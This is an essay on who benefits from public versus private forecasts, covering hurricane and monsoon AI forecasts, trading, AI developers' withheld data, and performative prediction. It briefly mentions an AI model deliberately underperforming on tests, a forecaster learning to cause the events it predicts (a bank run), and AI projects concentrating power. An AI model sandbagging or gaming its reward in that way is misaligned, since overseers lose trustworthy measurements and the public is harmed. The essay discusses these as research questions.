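Economists can estimate the social value of a weather forecast because they can observe the forecast, the weather and the damage. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) does this for the 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States between 2005 and 2022. Counties forecast to have hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection before landfall than counties forecast to have weaker winds. When forecasters underestimated the wind by 10 metres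 per second, a county's damage was $220 million higher than with a perfect forecast.

Nobody records everything people do to prepare for a hurricane, such as boarding up windows or driving inland. Molina and Rudik instead measured how damage and recovery spending rose with the square of the forecast error, after accounting for the actual strength of the wind and rain. They combined this with the uncertainty in each forecast to estimate how much a more precise one would have saved. They estimated that forecast improvements since 2007 cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane.

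The federal programme behind much of the improvement spent about $250 million from 2009 to 2019, and better forecasts of one average hurricane would save about eight times that. This slightly overstates the programme's return, since the forecasts also relied on satellites and research funded from other budgets. However, the saving from a single hurricane is also larger than the 2015 budget for all federal weather forecasting.

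A company would have collected only a fraction of that money, even if it had charged every household the full amount the household said better forecasts were worth. Surveys that Molina and Rudik cite suggest that households in at-risk areas value recent improvements in hurricane forecasts at about $300 million a year. At 31 hurricanes in 18 years, the estimated savings come to about $3.4 billion a year, roughly eleven times as much. The two figures don't measure quite the same improvements, and part of the savings goes to insurers and the government rather than households.

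Everyday temperature forecasts also save lives. In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) matched temperature forecasts to every recorded death in the United States over twelve years. More people died when a forecast was too mild, but a forecast that was too extreme didn't reduce deaths. These errors don't cancel out, so forecasts that are right on average still lead to deaths if they are often wrong on the day. Making the forecasts 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year, and Shrader and colleagues estimate that the public would pay $112 billion for this over the rest of the century. Even the low end of the annual value, about $2.1 billion, exceeds the National Weather Service's whole 2022 budget of under $1.3 billion.

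These studies value forecasts by what people did with them, which is Hirshleifer's test of social value.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

The largest public use of AI forecasting so far was in India in 2025. Farmers who sow after the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, and those who wait too long lose part of the season. India's weather department published a good forecast of when the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is a poor guide to when rain will start elsewhere. The agriculture ministry therefore sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages with the probabilities of when rain would start in their area.

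A University of Chicago initiative led the comparison of models and chose two open ones, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS, as a starting point. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ministry couldn't simply send out these models' forecasts because, at longer ranges, the models alone did no better than what a sensible farmer would already expect.

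That farmer knows whether the rain has started. For one area, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the monsoon begins in the week after 26 June. If it hasn't begun by that date, the earlier dates are ruled out and the chance rises to 42%. These figures imply that the monsoon starts after 26 June in only about 21% of years there (0.09 / 0.42 ≈ 0.21). Aitken and colleagues built a statistical model that updates this way every week, then blended it with the two AI models, giving more weight to whichever source is more reliable at each forecast range.

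In tests on years from 2000 to 2024 that were left out of the fitting, the blend's Brier score for forecasts one week ahead was about 15% better than the updating farmer's. The advantage shrank for longer-range forecasts but lasted to four weeks. In 2025, the monsoon reached Kerala very early and then stalled for more than two weeks. Forecasts started on 20 May by both AI models had predicted the pause, and the blend's Brier score that season was about 20% better than that of the historical average. This was one season, but the researchers publicly archived every forecast when they made it, so nobody could have altered the forecasts afterwards.

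*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), from the Press Information Bureau, reports that surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar found that between 31% and 52% of farmers changed their planting decisions because of forecast messages. The bureau is the Indian government's press office, and farmers who say a forecast changed their plans might have changed them anyway.

An earlier randomised trial gives firmer evidence that farmers act on monsoon forecasts. NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India* (2024) summarises the trial, in which Fiona Burlig and colleagues offered farmers in some of 250 villages in Telangana a forecast four to six weeks before the monsoon. Farmers responded to the same forecast in opposite ways, depending on what they had expected.

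| | Farmers who had expected an earlier monsoon | Farmers who had expected a later monsoon |
|---|---|---|
| Land under cultivation | 22% less | 15% more |
| Spending on farming | 10% less | 34% more |
| Farm profits | Lower | No change |

The farmers who got bad news made up for it by earning 47% more profit from other businesses, and their savings, net of debt, rose by $560 each.

Judged by farm profits alone, the forecast would have looked useless or harmful. Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should instead count how many farmers change their decisions, because a cautious farmer may reasonably choose a hardy seed that yields less in an average year. This assumes that farmers understand the forecast, since someone who misreads a text message may also change plans. The researchers therefore tested the wording of the messages with groups of farmers before sending them. Counting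 changed decisions also doesn't measure the benefit in money.

In May 2026 India's weather department launched its own AI forecast of the monsoon's arrival, which it issues every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* that it covers 3,196 blocks, the administrative units below districts, in 15 states and one union territory. Poorer countries may gain most from AI weather forecasting. Masiwal and colleagues note that one-day forecasts in some low-income countries have been worse than seven-day forecasts in rich ones, partly because physical models need supercomputers. They add that a weather service can run many of the open AI models cheaply.

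### Traders with their own meteorologists

Weather forecasts are also valuable to people who trade electricity, gas and crops. If a trader expects the wind to drop on Thursday, she can buy Thursday's power before others notice. *As the climate heats up, meteorology emerges as the new hot degree* (Sloan, 2024) cites a *Financial Times* report that the hedge fund Citadel had a team of about 20 forecasters who helped its commodities business make billions of dollars in revenue. That revenue also depended on traders, capital and a volatile gas market, so the forecasts account for only part of it. Hedgeweek reports that hedge funds hired 23% more weather scientists in 2024, and that top specialists earned $750,000 to $1 million.

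Some of this trading helps the public. A trader who buys Thursday's power raises its price, which gives gas plant owners a reason to have their plants ready. ECMWF points out that the Swiss trading firm DXT Commodities uses ECMWF data to predict wind, solar and hydroelectric output, which helps keep the grid in balance. The benefit is smallest when the only advantage is speed, as it is among high-speed traders, although a forecast that arrives 27 minutes early gives a grid operator some useful time.

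Public forecasts narrow traders' private advantage, as a widely available AI model does in other markets. They haven't ended it, because traders add their own models and data. DXT alone uses hundreds of models. Nobody has published a measurement of how much traders' profits changed after ECMWF opened its data.

### Warnings for paying customers

Michael Lewis's 2018 book *The Fifth Risk* describes how the weather company AccuWeather warned its business customers, but not the public, before a tornado hit Moore, Oklahoma, in March 2015, and advertised its success afterwards. Sending the warning to everyone would have cost the company very little and might have helped people who had no other notice.

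AccuWeather has a defence for warning only its customers. They pay for a warning about a particular factory or stretch of railway, and without their money the company might not have employed the people who issued it. Many meteorologists also think that official warnings should come from one source, because people who receive two conflicting ones may ignore both. Company forecasters could still share what they see with the official service, so that the information reaches the public through a single source.

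Companies have also complained that free public forecasts take away their customers. In 1991 the National Weather Service adopted a policy of not competing with services that companies provided or could provide. It later replaced this policy with a looser commitment to partnership. In 2005 Senator Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania, AccuWeather's home state, introduced a bill that would have largely limited the service to issuing severe-weather warnings and supplying data. Supporters said that the government shouldn't use taxes to undercut private firms. Opponents answered that the public would pay twice, once to make the forecast and again to read it. The bill never came to a vote.

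The companies' argument is strongest for specialised products, because a government that offers free forecasts for individual wind farms competes with private firms and makes taxpayers subsidise the farms' owners. The argument is weakest for the general forecast, which the government has to make anyway for its own warnings.

Europe's experience suggests that free data helps private firms more than it hurts them. Dennis Schulze, who chairs the trade association for Europe's private weather companies, welcomed ECMWF's decision and called data "a fuel for these businesses". ECMWF's officials said that free releases usually bring in more paying customers, who want technical support and data in a convenient form.

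Private firms provide things that public services often don't. MetDesk, for example, blends data from ECMWF and the Met Office into forecasts for roads and railways, while other firms collect new observations. Cleantech Group's *As AI Weather Forecasting Speeds Are Commoditized, Value Is Moving to Accuracy* argues that startups won't win on better models alone and will need data that others lack. It cites the $175 million that Tomorrow.io raised in February 2026. Preseen's investor made much the same case for satellite images and procurement records. If companies own the best new sensors, the free exchange could cover a shrinking share of the data forecasters use. Governments can prevent some of this by buying the readings, as the United States has done with Spire's satellite data, but they must pay extra or negotiate for the right to share them.

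### What is missing for elections, markets and wars

Weather services can publish forecasts safely because publishing them doesn't change the weather. A hurricane forecast may lead people to leave the coast, but it doesn't change the storm's course, whereas a forecast of an election or an attack can change what voters or generals do. Countries also rarely compete over the weather. A better forecast of rain in Spain doesn't harm Portugal, but a government with a better forecast of a war can use it against the other side.

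Sharing data is easier in some fields than others. Pollsters publish many of their election polls, and securities law requires listed companies to disclose their results, which is roughly similar to the data sharing WMO asks of its members. War has no comparable arrangement, because each side hides its troop movements and no government expects a rival to share its plans in return.

Public money pays for most of the world's weather observations. For political events, the nearest equivalent to those observations is news reporting, which readers and advertisers mostly pay for. An AI system can turn the news into a forecast for a few dollars, but it can't replace a reporter in a border town, and no treaty obliges anyone to keep one there. A public forecasting service for world events would therefore need a reliable supply of reporting as well as a good model.

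Weather forecasters also build a track record quickly. A service that forecasts tomorrow's rain for 100 towns collects 36,500 scores in a year. Neighbouring towns have similar weather, so the scores aren't independent, but users still soon learn which forecasters to trust. By contrast, there have been only 15 American presidential elections since 1965, and a language model's training data usually includes the results. Masiwal and colleagues could test their models on past monsoons that were not in the training data.

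## What does the public lose if the best forecasts stay private?

Keeping the best forecasts private can hurt people who wouldn't look for one, even though anyone can already pay a few dollars for a forecast nearly as good as the best known ones. Many people who could use a forecast don't know it exists, and some would rather not see it. The Indian farmers who received monsoon probabilities by text message hadn't asked for them, and few would have bought them from a startup's website.

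### Why selling forecasts may not be enough

One of FutureSearch's staff argued early in 2026 that somebody should publish forecasts on important questions as well as sell them. A transport minister who has promised that a new railway will open by 2030 has little reason to ask an AI system that would put the chance at 10%. If the forecast is public, journalists, opposition politicians and the towns along the line can raise it even if the minister objects.

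Forecasters who publish also don't need to win customers for their forecasts to reach people. Chatbots draw on public information, so a published probability can reach someone who asks a chatbot whether to buy a house near a planned station, even if they have never heard of AI forecasting.

A public forecast also gives opposing sides the same starting point. *Design sketches* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that narratives are much harder to manipulate when many people have access to similar analyses. Suppose a factory's owner assures workers that their jobs are safe, but a good forecaster puts the chance of closure within two years at 60%. One worker who buys that forecast can't do much with it, but if it is public, the union, the bank and the local council all have it, and the owner knows they do.

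A forecast given only as a number probably won't change the mind of someone whose career depends on a plan. FutureSearch therefore proposes publishing the reasoning too, with a source for each claim, the assumptions, and the searches that failed to find contrary evidence. Traders have little reason to write this down, because explaining a bet helps their rivals. The owner of an AI system can have the system's agents divide up the research on a hard question, store what they learn for the next question, and spend as much effort on explaining a forecast as on making it.

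The same FutureSearch employee spent a few days testing whether AI could do this for questions about the future of AI. The employee wrote 12 broad questions, such as whether AI will lead to extreme concentration of power. AI models broke these into narrower ones, such as whether the United States and China will set up a joint group to verify AI safety commitments by the end of 2027. The employee picked the 36 most promising, had an AI agent split each into ten research tasks, and ran the research and forecast for the five questions that looked most interesting.

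The employee gave the models 9 out of 10 for identifying important questions, 7 for research, and 6.5 for turning the evidence into forecasts. Some questions had deadlines too early to be interesting or asked about outdated AI models. When forecasting whether an AI developer will confirm that one of its models deliberately did badly on a test, the agent gave too much weight to British government researchers' finding no such case in about 3,000 records.

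This is weak evidence for the larger argument. One person designed the test, chose the best examples and marked the results, and nobody could check the forecasts against outcomes because the events hadn't happened yet. AI forecasters have improved since then, so the accuracy marks may now be too low. But the experiment tested only whether AI can write useful forecasts, and the case for publishing them depends on whether people would read them and act on them.

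### When only some people have the forecast

If the best forecasts stay private, their owners can also use them to profit at other people's expense. Suppose a family owns land that will be worth $1 million if the government builds a motorway junction nearby and $200,000 if it doesn't. The family, like most people, thinks the chance is 20%, so it values the land at $360,000. A property company's forecaster puts the chance at 70%, which makes the land worth $760,000 on average. The company offers $400,000 and the family gladly accepts. The sale doesn't change the land, so it mostly transfers wealth from the family to the company, as in Hirshleifer's example.

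If landowners learn that buyers have much better forecasts, some will grow suspicious of any good offer and refuse to sell. Society then loses the benefits of sales that would have helped both sides.

A better forecast lets a lobbying group have more influence with the same budget. Suppose an industry group can afford to campaign against only one of ten bills. Its campaign will cut the bill's chance of passing by 20 points if the vote is close and do nothing otherwise, and two of the ten votes will be close. If the group picks a bill at random, the average cut is four points. If it can predict which votes will be close, the cut is 20 points. A citizens' group without the forecast may not find out which votes were close until afterwards.

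Election campaigns could gain in a similar way. Astral Codex Ten expects political consultants to ask AI forecasters how an advertisement would change a candidate's chances. If only one party has a good system, it can drop its weak messages before the public sees them, but much of this advantage cancels out if both parties' systems are equally good. A government that wanted to stay in power illegally could use forecasts to look for the moment when the army and the courts were least likely to resist.

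*Extreme power concentration*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a more extreme possibility, in which the leading AI projects run millions of systems that are smarter and faster than people. Such a project would have many sources of power besides forecasting, but forecasts would make the others more effective, because the project could use them to decide which deals to offer and which opponents to worry about.

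The public loses more if the gap between private and public forecasts is large, but the known gap is small. Forethought worries that if forecasts keep improving with more computing, the actors who can afford the most computing will outmanoeuvre everyone else. So far the gains look modest. In Bridgewater's tests, using ten agents and a supervisor instead of one agent reduced the Brier score by only about 5%. Private data and unreleased models seem more likely than extra spending on a public model to open a large gap.

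Forethought's best guess is that forecasting tools will do more good than harm, especially if access is broad, but it says people should revisit this judgement. It expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, with the public benefiting indirectly, for example through better news articles. During that period, the public would depend on organisations that have reasons to share only some of what they learn.

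### What AI developers know about AI

A few companies hold much of the evidence about the future of AI. For example, outsiders trying to predict when AI will be able to do most AI research would like to know how good the companies' unreleased models are and how much they already speed up that research.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, got unusual access to Anthropic's internal data and documents for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which means Anthropic would make a year's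 worth of progress in about four to nine months.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so outside analysts might read it differently if they were able to see it.

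An earlier case shows that readers of a public report can miss how uncertain a company is. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its researchers less than twice as fast. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version gave a central estimate just below double. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

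The chair of the House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December for the same reason the company had given METR. She accepted that withholding the material makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't stop Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

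Anthropic's reason is stronger for methods than for measurements. If Anthropic described how Claude speeds up experiments, a rival could copy the methods, which might make the race between developers faster and more dangerous. A figure for the overall speed-up would be much less useful to a rival, though it might encourage one to invest more. Byrne's proposal would largely avoid both problems, but it would inform only a few members of parliament, not outside forecasters.

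Other developers have recently published more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. Forecasters often measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a person. An extrapolation from public benchmarks suggested that by September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Real work is messier than a benchmark. Anthropic has released less data of this kind, so Naam couldn't check whether it is far ahead of the other two.

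#### How far off the outside forecasts were

Outside forecasters made the opposite mistake on benchmarks and mathematics, where they expected too little progress. The table shows forecasts from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would solve an open maths problem like the Millennium Prize ones | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
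| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd, August 2025) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time on METR's benchmark | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

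The summer forecast of a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 belongs with these. It proves little by itself, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. But a run of misses in the same direction is hard to explain by luck.

Private evidence might have improved these forecasts. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. That is about a century of continuous work by one agent. OpenAI announced the solution on 8 September. Whether it came in 2026 depended partly on whether a company chose to pay for it, which outsiders couldn't know. Todd also found that AI company leaders' forecasts were the closest overall, though what they predicted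 within six months usually took six to 18 months. They may have been closer because they had seen the unreleased models, or because people who sell AI always predict fast progress and this time it came.

Some of the errors had nothing to do with secrecy. Todd attributes his early misses to placing his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster recent one, and to misreading how benchmark scores rise. He fixed both by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Others with the same public information were too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

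Developers' measurements would help least in forecasting how people respond to AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI goes, and that the people who predicted AI's capabilities well have a much worse record on those subjects.

### Would people use good forecasts?

The case for publishing assumes that better forecasts lead to better decisions. Abramov (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, doubts this, although he was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. He estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He says forecasters can't show that their work improved decisions, the way charities that distribute malaria nets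 can show that theirs saved lives. He adds that if forecasts were really useful, more of the money would go to hiring forecasters for important questions and less to building platforms.

One reader of Abramov's post had used prediction markets on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating a conference venue and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep there. Abramov found this interesting but didn't change his mind. Another reader credited prediction markets with stopping news outlets from publishing forecasts like the 99% ones some ran before the 2016 American election. But someone replied that two markets had Hillary Clinton at 83% and 91% that October, while Nate Silver's statistical model gave her 68% the night before the vote.

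The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive answered that its forecasts have informed AI companies' safety policies and senior American security officials, but that the institute can't share most of the details. In one public example, its forecasters predicted that AI would soon max out most existing benchmarks, which contributed to a large donor's decision to fund harder ones. The chief executive also admitted that forecasting research has had far less effect than he had hoped. So the best evidence that people use forecasts is largely private, and it comes from someone whose organisation depends on people using them.

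Astral Codex Ten raises a different doubt, that even a public AI forecast may not change much. Governments already adopt policies that almost no expert supports, and they may ignore an AI expert too. People still post claims that the chatbot on their phone would correct in seconds. Scott Alexander noticed the same reluctance to accept an AI's answer in himself. He asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. People he works with are putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at.

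He may have been right, since forecasters' record on AI is poor. But someone who simply disliked the answer could give the same excuse. One way to tell the difference is to check a forecaster's record on similar questions, which outsiders can do only if its forecasts are public. Alexander's more hopeful argument is that if AI systems make some very good calls over the next several years, people may slowly come to rely on them, much as a run of bad calls made people trust experts less.

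Organisations haven't shown much interest in forecast accuracy so far. Robin Hanson's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011) discusses a complaint by Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock that companies and governments spend huge sums on forecasts and almost nothing on checking their accuracy. Some buyers may want a forecast mainly to justify what they already plan to do.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment comparing the decisions of officials who get accurate forecasts with those of officials who don't. The closest thing is the randomised trial with farmers in Telangana, who changed how much land they planted in response to forecasts. The farmers were about to decide how much to plant and would live with the result. The American intelligence analysts who ignored their own prediction market had no such decision to make and would not bear the consequences.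 This suggests that keeping forecasts private harms the public most where people could act on them themselves, such as in deciding when to plant, move house or change jobs. Testing officials would also be cheap. A government could send weekly AI forecasts of flu admissions to a random half of its hospital managers and see whether their wards ran short of beds less often.

### Forecasting what a policy would do

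One reason officials ignore forecasts may be that most don't address the decisions they face. A finance minister can't do much with a 30% chance of recession. She needs to know how cutting taxes would change that chance. AI has lagged on such conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute finds that decision-makers often value them most, and FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer them.

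Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. In Alexander's example, a party is choosing between a moderate and a socialist, and the socialist would do a little worse whatever the state of the economy.

| | Moderate's chance of winning | Socialist's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| In a recession | 90% | 85% |
| No recession | 45% | 35% |

Suppose also that the party usually picks a socialist only when times are bad, so the chance that the country is in recession is 90% if it picks the socialist and 20% if it picks the moderate. The correct conditional forecasts are then an 80% chance of winning with the socialist and 54% with the moderate. The socialist's forecast is higher because the socialist's nomination is a sign of a recession, which helps the party win. A party that followed the forecasts would therefore choose the weaker candidate.

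To find the effect of the choice itself, a forecaster has to compare the candidates under the same conditions. If the overall chance of a recession is 50%, the moderate would win 67.5% of the time and the socialist 60%. Real cases involve many more factors, and ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations. An AI system could work through all of them, though no human team would. According to Alexander, at least one company already does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The answer will still be wrong if the system leaves out a factor that matters.

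Researchers also struggle to check these forecasts because only one option is ever carried out. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one decision, and replay it many times to see what difference the decision made. An AI system that predicts those differences well has shown that it understands the task, though a game with fixed rules is much simpler than an economy.

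If forecasts stay private, the public loses one way to check their accuracy. Suppose 200 cities are each considering a congestion charge, and an AI system forecasts traffic in each city with and without one. Only one of each city's two forecasts can ever be scored, because the city either adopts the charge or doesn't. But if 80 cities adopt it and 120 don't, researchers with all the forecasts can score 80 forecasts of traffic with a charge and 120 of traffic without one. This is a weaker test than a randomised trial, because the cities that adopt the charge will differ from those that don't. If each city buys its forecasts privately, nobody can run this test.

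## Can publishing an accurate forecast do harm?

An accurate forecast can leave its readers worse off, because real people face different risks and react to what they read. In Hirshleifer's harvest example, by contrast, a public forecast was at worst useless, because everyone had the same crops and nobody could insure anybody else.

### News that arrives before the insurance

Suppose two farmers farm beside the same river. It will flood one of their farms this year, but neither knows which. The farmer whose land floods will earn nothing, and the other will earn 100. The square root of income measures how well off each farmer is, as logarithms do for Hirshleifer. If they agree in advance to split their earnings, each gets 50, which is worth √50, or about 7.07.

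Suppose a forecaster announces which farm will flood before the farmers have made the deal. The farmer whose land will stay dry has no reason to share, so one ends up at 10 and the other at 0, an average of 5. The forecast has stopped them from insuring each other, though the flood is no worse than before. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect.

A warning can also help the unlucky farmer save part of her crop. The table assumes she can save 30 units.

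| What happens | Dry farm | Flooded farm | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| They insure, with no forecast | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |
| Forecast comes first, nothing saved | 100 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Forecast comes first, 30 units saved | 100 | 30 | 7.74 |
| They insure, then get the forecast and save 30 units | 65 | 65 | 8.06 |

Even a badly timed warning is better than none if it saves more than about 17 units, but the farmers do best when they insure first and hear the forecast afterwards.

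Keeping the forecast private doesn't protect the insurance. If only an insurance company has it, the company will refuse to cover the farm that is about to flood. If only the farmer has it, she will buy as much cover as she can, and insurers will raise their prices for everyone.

The better remedy is for people to buy insurance before the forecast comes out. America's federal flood insurance programme usually makes new customers wait 30 days before their cover starts. Hurricane forecasts look only about a week ahead, so few people can wait for one before buying, and publishing it stops hardly anyone from getting insured. This would no longer work if an AI system could predict floods two years ahead, because most home insurance runs for one year. Insurers would then have to sell longer contracts before the forecasts came out.

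### Leaning too hard on a number everyone has seen

People often want to act in line with others as well as to be right. A shop owner, for example, wants prices that suit next year's demand but are close to her rivals' prices. A public forecast helps her estimate demand and, because she knows her rivals have read it too, predict what they will charge. She therefore gives it more weight than its accuracy justifies and neglects what she has learned from her own customers. If the forecast is wrong, all the shops make the same mistake.

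Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that this can make public information harmful. In their model, r is the weight people put on matching others rather than on being right. The public forecast has precision α and each person's private information has precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. Each person gives the public forecast a weight of α / (α + (1 − r)β), although the most accurate weight would be α / (α + β). One person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so only accuracy affects total welfare. The table shows the results when r = 0.75 and β = 1.

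| Precision of the public forecast | Weight people give it | Most accurate weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 0.22 |

Many people took this as a warning to central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that the harmful range is narrow. Making a public forecast more precise can do harm only if people care more about matching others than about being right, and if private information is more than eight times as precise as the forecast. At that point the forecast's typical error is at least 2.8 times as large as a private individual's. When the public forecast and private information are equally precise, people are better off with the forecast than without it. Morris, Shin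 and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in their own *Social Value of Public Information*.

A superior AI forecast is by definition at least as good as most readers' own information, so it falls well outside the range where publishing does harm. The finding that publishing can do harm is a better argument against publicising weak forecasts under a famous name.

Morris and colleagues showed that a more precise public forecast can do worse than a less precise one if its errors overlap with people's private errors. They worried about a central bank that shapes market opinion and then reads that opinion for clues. An AI forecaster that copies market prices would have the same problem if the traders who set those prices read its forecasts. James and Lawler (2007) found in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* that the case for silence is considerably stronger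 when the publisher can also act on what it knows, as a central bank does by changing interest rates. That might apply to a finance ministry with its own forecaster, but hardly to a startup.

#### When people stop finding things out

Svensson's reply takes people's private information as given, but a good public forecast may change how much of it they gather or use. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) considers an investor who hears from a supplier that a company's sales are rising. If AI can already infer likely sales from published reports, the supplier's clue changes her forecast less, so she trades on it less and the price reflects less of it. In the paper's experiments, with larger models, forecasts were better on average but prices responded less to new private information.

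Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a similar loss over a longer period. In their model, people who work out their own decisions also add a little to what their community knows. Accurate AI advice makes that effort less worthwhile, and above a certain accuracy the shared knowledge can eventually disappear. People in the model are best off with advice of intermediate accuracy. Shared knowledge disappears only if people readily cut their effort when they get good advice, and nobody has measured whether they do so for forecasts. Harford points out that officials who work through scenarios together learn something they wouldn't learn from reading the answer.

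These harms grow as forecasts improve, so they are more relevant to superior AI than Morris and Shin's result is. But a private forecast that many firms buy would discourage those firms' own research just as much. Publishers can reduce the harm by giving the evidence behind each forecast, so that readers can see when it leaves out something they know.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

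*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, defines performative prediction as prediction that can change reality. The change can make the forecast come true or make it false.

A bank run is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm, but they will all withdraw their money if a trusted forecaster puts the chance above 20%. If the forecaster publishes 5%, the forecast is right. If it publishes 99%, the depositors run and the bank fails because it can't repay everyone at once. The 99% forecast then gets a Brier score of 0.0001, while the 5% forecast has an expected score of 0.0475 (lower is better).

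A system rewarded for accuracy on live, widely read forecasts could therefore learn to cause the events it predicts. Training on past questions, as Mantic does, avoids this because a forecast made today can't change what has already happened.

An epidemic warning is usually self-defeating. Suppose an outbreak has an 80% chance if nobody acts. Officials vaccinate more people when the published forecast is higher, which lowers the chance steadily, down to 10% for a forecast of 100%. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the real chance drops to 24%. If it publishes 24%, officials vaccinate fewer people and the real chance is 63%, so both forecasts are wrong.

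Here, 47% is the only forecast that stays accurate once published, because it leads to just enough vaccination to make the chance 47%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the search for such forecasts through the twentieth century. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that there are forecasts that remain accurate after people react to them. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can find them efficiently without knowing in advance how people will respond. But the algorithm learns from many similar cases, and there are few to learn from before a war.

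Perdomo also shows that the accurate forecast may be bad to publish. The outbreak is almost five times as likely after a 47% forecast as after a 100% forecast. In his own example, the probability of an event is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. A forecaster who always says about 50% is almost perfectly calibrated but gives people no information, while one who always says 0% is right 99 times out of 100, because the event then has a 1% chance of happening.

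If health officials exaggerate a risk, people will stop believing them once they notice. It is better to publish two forecasts, for example an 80% chance of an outbreak without vaccination and a 10% chance with a full vaccination programme. Neither becomes wrong when people act on it, and officials can see why the full programme is worthwhile. This requires forecasting the effects of a policy, which is the kind of forecasting AI has been worst at.

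#### Why good precautions look like mistakes

Suppose ten cities receive this warning and all vaccinate fully. On average, eight would have had an outbreak without vaccination, but only one does. Vaccination has prevented seven outbreaks, and the other two cities were never going to have one. Residents of all nine cities without an outbreak see an expensive programme and no disease, so they can't tell whether vaccination protected them.

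*The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), by the economist Alex Tabarrok, argues that the more people believe a warning beforehand, the less credit they give it afterwards. Tabarrok says one critic of his work called the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer exaggerated, although the predicted harm was avoided partly because governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. Politicians who expect this reaction may prefer responding to disasters over preventing them.

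Levmore agrees that this can happen but doubts that it always leads to too little caution. A leader who ignores a warning may lose office if the disaster happens. People may also value the precaution for its own sake, as when a student studies after her teacher warns that she will fail, then passes and is grateful. Some warnings lead to too much caution. If a politician predicts an attack and the country arms itself, its rival may arm too, which makes the prediction seem justified.

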